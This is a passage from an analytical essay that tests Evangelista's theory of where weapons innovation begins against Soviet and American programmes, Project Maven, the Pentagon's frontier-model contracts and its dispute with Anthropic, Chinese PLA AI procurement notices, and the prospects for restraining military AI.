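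Anti-satellite weapons come closer to a reversal of roles. After the Soviet Union had deployed IS and resumed testing it, President Gerald Ford ordered an American counterpart in January 1977. The United States tested the resulting air-launched weapon in 1984, and the Soviet Union then responded with Kontakt. When the United States was the follower, the initiative came from the top, as it had with the moon landing. The reversal is not complete, because the United States had kept a few nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles in the Pacific in the 1960s. Still, a country's position as leader or follower explains both cases more easily than its domestic structure does.

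Evangelista's best reply is that domestic structure may explain which country leads. If Soviet planning and secrecy discouraged novelty, as Alexander's evidence suggests, then the Soviet Union was usually behind partly because of its institutions. This is reasonable, but American wealth and a stronger electronics industry would have produced the same lead, and two superpowers are too few cases to separate these causes.

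### Radiological weapons and Russia's recent missiles

Potter and colleagues extended the comparison to more countries by studying radiological weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Egypt and Iraq. They used Evangelista's stages as a source of questions. Their history is valuable because no armed force ever adopted these weapons, whereas most studies of weapons innovation, including Project Hindsight, start with weapons that succeeded.

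The American programme began as Evangelista would expect. Scientists and technical officials persuaded enough military colleagues to get a programme that included field tests, but they failed to win over the wider armed services, Congress or the rest of the executive branch. They did not use a foreign threat to make their case, partly because American intelligence did not know that the Soviet Union was pursuing the same weapons. The weapons were technically difficult to produce, nobody found a compelling mission for them, and funding went to chemical and nuclear weapons instead. In Evangelista's terms, the advocates had a technocratic initiative and some consensus, but no open window and no high-level endorsement.

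The Soviet radiological weapons programme ran for about a decade from 1947 and resembled the American one in many ways. Concern about American interest in these weapons helped to start it, which fits Evangelista's account. But the programme also had its own advocates, and their departure contributed to its decline, along with changing views of the threat, bureaucratic barriers and competition from chemical and nuclear weapons. If Soviet weapons depended only on orders from above, the loss of a few advocates should have mattered much less.

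Iraq is a bigger problem for the domestic-structure explanation. Saddam Hussein's government was highly centralised, but Potter and colleagues describe it as unusually welcoming to scientific entrepreneurs with ideas for novel weapons. Iraq tested three prototype radiological devices in the mid-1980s, and one of the main advocates was Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and head of the Military Industrialization Corporation. A single technological entrepreneur also appears to have driven Egypt's project, though much of the evidence is circumstantial. Centralised governments can evidently be open to ideas from below if their leaders want to hear them.

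Russia's recent weapons appear to continue the Soviet pattern. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new delivery systems, including a hypersonic glider called Avangard and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. *Russia's novel strategic weapons* (Alvira, 2022) summarises a study by Hanna Notte and colleagues of these two weapons, the nuclear-powered underwater drone Poseidon, and the missiles Kinzhal and Tsirkon. Notte and colleagues found that Russia developed all five in response to external factors. Avangard and Burevestnik were responses to American missile defence, while Kinzhal and Tsirkon seem to have come from a perceived need to match American precision weapons. But internal factors affected the scope and pace of the work, and most of the projects built on Soviet programmes that had never reached service.

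That Soviet inheritance makes the order of events less clear. Avangard descends from Albatros, the last project in the table above. A design bureau proposed the gliding warhead in the 1980s as one more way to defeat SDI. The missile meant to carry it failed to win approval in 1989, but the glider flew twice in 1990. Podvig notes that it flew again in 2004, this time as part of Russia's response to new American missile defences. The same device has served as the answer to two American programmes about twenty years apart. American missile defence probably explains why Russia eventually paid for the glider, but the design already existed. Notte and colleagues also had to rely on public Russian sources, declassified intelligence and satellite images, and Russian officials have an obvious interest in describing their weapons as replies to American ones. An archive like Kataev's might show that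 more of these projects began inside the industry.

Evangelista's claim about the United States has held up best of his three, provided that "from below" includes military officers as well as technologists. It fits tactical nuclear weapons and the failed radiological programme. Brown's bomber cases do not contradict it, but they rule out the stronger claim that American weapons generally start with technologists. Domestic structure remains a plausible cause, but nobody has separated its effect from that of technological leadership. The claim that the Soviet system stifled initiative has held up worst, because the Soviet defence industry promoted its own projects much as American laboratories did.

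## Where military AI comes from

Evangelista compared two countries that differed in both their institutions and their technological position, so he could not separate the two effects. Comparing two American cases at least holds the country constant. Project Maven began in 2017 with a task that the Pentagon set. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began as civilian products that companies later offered to the military. Both cases are far newer than Evangelista's book, so their fit with his patterns is inferred from dates and documents.

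### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed a memorandum that created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. The team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work told the team to label data, obtain algorithms and add them to existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

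This looks mostly like requirements pull. The user had a problem specific enough to favour one kind of tool, software that recognises objects in images. Work began the memorandum by citing increasingly capable adversaries, so the threat was part of his argument. The funding is harder to classify, because companies and universities had paid for much of the progress in image recognition and the Pentagon paid to adapt it.

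Work may also have chosen the task to suit the technology. He had promoted AI for several years as a way to stay ahead of China and Russia, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, described it as a pilot project that would help spread AI through the department. Image recognition was one of the things neural networks did best in 2017, so an official looking for a first use of AI could well have picked drone video even if the troops had more pressing problems.

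Maven fits innovation from above better than innovation from below. Robert Work, who started it, was the Pentagon's second most senior official and was worried about foreign competitors. If the domestic structure Evangelista describes determined where innovation begins, an American programme should have begun from below.

Toh and Mullins (2026) describe what became of the project in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. Google, the main industrial partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over its contract. The most important result is the Maven Smart System, a command and control platform that combines data from military sensors, commercial brokers and the open web and helps staff choose targets. The US military has used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Public money paid for the platform's development, but Palantir owns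 it and licenses it to the United States and its allies. The task that Work set in 2017 explains only a small part of what the system now does. Much of its newer capability comes from large language models, which have a different origin.

### Frontier models and the contracts of July 2025

Frontier models are a fairly clear case of technology push. Companies developed them for civilian customers with money from investors and sales. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, contrasts AI in general with other military technologies, which governments funded to meet national security needs. The companies took up military work gradually. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. That November, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir to supply its model Claude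 to American defence and intelligence agencies.

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for important national security missions. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon did not specify which missions. The Pentagon had mentioned only broad areas such as logistics and intelligence analysis, though officials may have had specific missions in mind and kept them secret. The public evidence suggests that the Pentagon chose the technology and the suppliers before it had decided on the uses.

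The timing of the threat is less informative here because, although executives at some of these companies were talking about competition with China before they had Pentagon contracts, they had already built and sold several generations of models by then.

### From push to a dispute over specifications

Once the Pentagon had the models, it began asking for changes. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published contract records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One version of an expanded OpenAI contract called for "minimal refusal rates", meaning the model should rarely decline a military user's request. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the expanded contract.

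OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract included the clause. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later. It is unclear what OpenAI accepted, but the company says that the Pentagon proposed the wording and OpenAI rejected it, so there is little doubt that the Pentagon wanted the change.

The dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave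 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

In both disputes the military stated a need and asked technologists to meet it, but the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on an existing product, not the invention of a language model. Technology push therefore explains where the models came from, while requirements pull explains some of the later pressure to change them.

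Some of the new specifications have little to do with war. In October 2026 a Pentagon procurement official sent buyers template contract language on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, traces this language to an executive order by President Trump that covers federal agencies generally. The government demands this as a customer, but no armed force needed it to solve a military problem.

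### Replacing Anthropic

Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks, and Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System, so removing it took months. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other suppliers and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

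The department missed its early September deadline. A BBC report from early October, published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said the department had since stopped using Anthropic's tools. Toh and Mullins, writing later that month, still doubted that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so they are weak evidence about October. Michael said users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

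The legal dispute is still open. Hegseth had acted under two laws, and in late August a federal district judge in California ruled against the Pentagon under one of them, calling its actions "illegal and baseless". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so.

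### Why Evangelista's stages fit poorly

Evangelista's American sequence assumes that inventors need the government's money. They recruit allies and wait for an open window because without high-level endorsement their weapon may never get beyond a prototype. A company with a large civilian market doesn't depend on endorsement in this way. OpenAI would have built its models without its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about one percent a year of the roughly $10 billion in annual revenue it was reporting in June 2025.

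Evangelista also assumes that technologists want the military to adopt their invention and have to persuade the leadership. In February 2026 the leadership wanted to use the model more widely than its makers would allow, and none of his stages covers an inventor who refuses. In his account, an American inventor could take a rejected idea to another sponsor, but here the buyer had the alternatives and offered other suppliers the terms the makers had rejected.

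Refusing still hurt the supplier, because the exclusion bars both the department and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, reports that a bipartisan group of former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Evangelista's idea of a weak state only partly describes this case, because the American state did not get the terms it wanted from a major supplier but was strong enough to shut it out of military work.

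### Who may start a programme

The official process for starting an American weapons programme changed during the same period. From 2003, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) governed formal requirements. An armed service submitted a document describing a gap in its capabilities and what it needed to fill that gap. For important programmes, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers, had to validate the document before development could go ahead.

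In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders ordered the end of JCIDS and told the council to stop validating the services' own requirements. The council was instead to rank the services' most important shared operational problems. The same order created a board to direct money towards these problems and an organisation to bring companies in early to experiment with solutions.

A service now has more freedom to start a programme on its own authority, and a company can demonstrate a solution before anyone has written a detailed requirement. In practice, this process probably leaves more room for technology push, because a firm that takes part in the early experiments can influence the eventual requirement. Officially, the process begins with a military problem, which sounds like requirements pull.

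The overhaul cannot explain how the two American cases began. Maven started with a memorandum from Work, and the Pentagon announced the four frontier-model contracts a month before it abolished JCIDS. Officials could already bypass the old process, for example through flexible prototype agreements exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they preferred flexible contracts, which let them revise a product as they develop it, over contracts with fixed requirements. If more programmes start this way, historians will learn even less about a weapon's origins from the date of its formal requirement.

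### Chinese procurement notices

For China, the most detailed public evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its researchers collected notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and Chinese defence firms published when they bought AI. The main studies are *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

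| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 343 contract notices, April to November 2020 | Most suppliers were private technology companies, not state-owned defence firms |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices, 2023–24 | Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for proposals, 2023–24 | Many requests sought ways to counter American advantages, especially at sea and in space |

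Some of this looks like innovation from above. Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for bringing AI and other new technologies into warfare, and state policy encourages civilian firms to work for the military. The emphasis on tracking American ships and countering American satellites also fits the pattern Evangelista described in the Soviet Union, where leaders responded to foreign capabilities. State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties still lead the market, taking eleven of the top fifteen places in McFaul and colleagues' data.

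But the individual projects are small. The 2,090 award notices that gave a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Probasco and colleagues found that many requests allowed only three to six months for the work, and they identified no requests for major weapons systems. They think the PLA is experimenting widely and expects some projects to fail. An instruction from Xi to use more AI does not specify which device to build, so someone below him must be choosing the projects.

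There are also signs of technology push. Some requests were for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the buyer wanted a technology that a commercial developer already offered. In another case, a former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016. The company later sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon. However, its founder's background and its funding from provincial governments make it less independent than its ownership suggests.

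OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons, and a contract for Shanghai Jiao Tong University "to make the idea a reality". This would be initiative from below if the university's own researchers thought of it first, but the contract alone isn't enough to show that they did.

Procurement notices throughout the collection overstate requirements pull, because they record a demand only after a military unit has made it formal and leave out any earlier approach from a company. The samples also exclude classified purchases, which probably include the most important weapons. Because China trails the United States in frontier models, even clear evidence of orders from above could reflect its position as a follower rather than its institutions. The notices are good evidence of what PLA units want,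 but they don't show who first had the ideas.

### Restraining a technology with civilian origins

Marek Thee wanted to slow the arms race by limiting money for military research. That would do little to restrain frontier models, because civilian customers and investors pay for them. Evangelista's reasoning implies that a government should stop a weapon while the project is small and has few defenders, but a frontier model may already have a large civilian market by the time it becomes a military project. Stopping its development would mean restricting civilian AI, which would do much more economic harm and meet much more political opposition than closing a weapons laboratory. The military uses are also hard to separate from harmless ones. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon staff can use their version of ChatGPT to fill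 in travel forms. Models of the same kind help analysts choose targets in Maven.

In *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on military technology, argued that civilian advances do not transfer easily to autonomous weapons. Armed forces and technology companies have different working cultures and ways of buying, some civilian experts refuse military work, and civilian products need considerable adaptation before soldiers can rely on them in combat.

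Experience with frontier models supports this argument more for weapons than for software. The Pentagon put Claude on classified networks and then replaced most of it within about six months of the removal order, which suggests that the military can adopt language models fairly easily for intelligence analysis and planning. Autonomous weapons are harder because they also need sensors and a vehicle, and must keep working while an enemy tries to jam or deceive them. Even office software can be difficult to adopt. One official told Vincent in September 2026 that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because the official could not build agents on the Pentagon's platform.

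If Verbruggen is right, restraint is most practical in the adaptation work, such as collecting military data, testing a system for combat and connecting a model to a weapon. Governments pay for much of this work and can set conditions on it without restricting civilian AI. Such conditions do less to restrain software that recommends targets to human staff, because a general-purpose model needs much less adaptation for that job.

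Refusals by single companies have done little to restrain military AI. Palantir replaced Google on Maven after 2018, and other model companies replaced Anthropic in 2026. A limit would be more effective if every leading supplier held to it or Congress made it law. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a more modest bill in October 2026. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more to report on their security practices and on worrying behaviour by their models, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon would learn more about what it is buying, but the bill would not limit how the military uses it.

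Countries would also find it difficult to agree on limits and verify them. Evangelista's trade, in which the United States would restrain its technology and the Soviet Union would reduce its numbers, depended partly on forces that inspectors could count, such as tanks. Inspectors cannot count copies of an AI model as they count tanks, and each government would want to exempt its civilian industry. Limits on what armed forces may connect to their weapons would not restrict that industry, but inspectors would still need access to military software to verify compliance.
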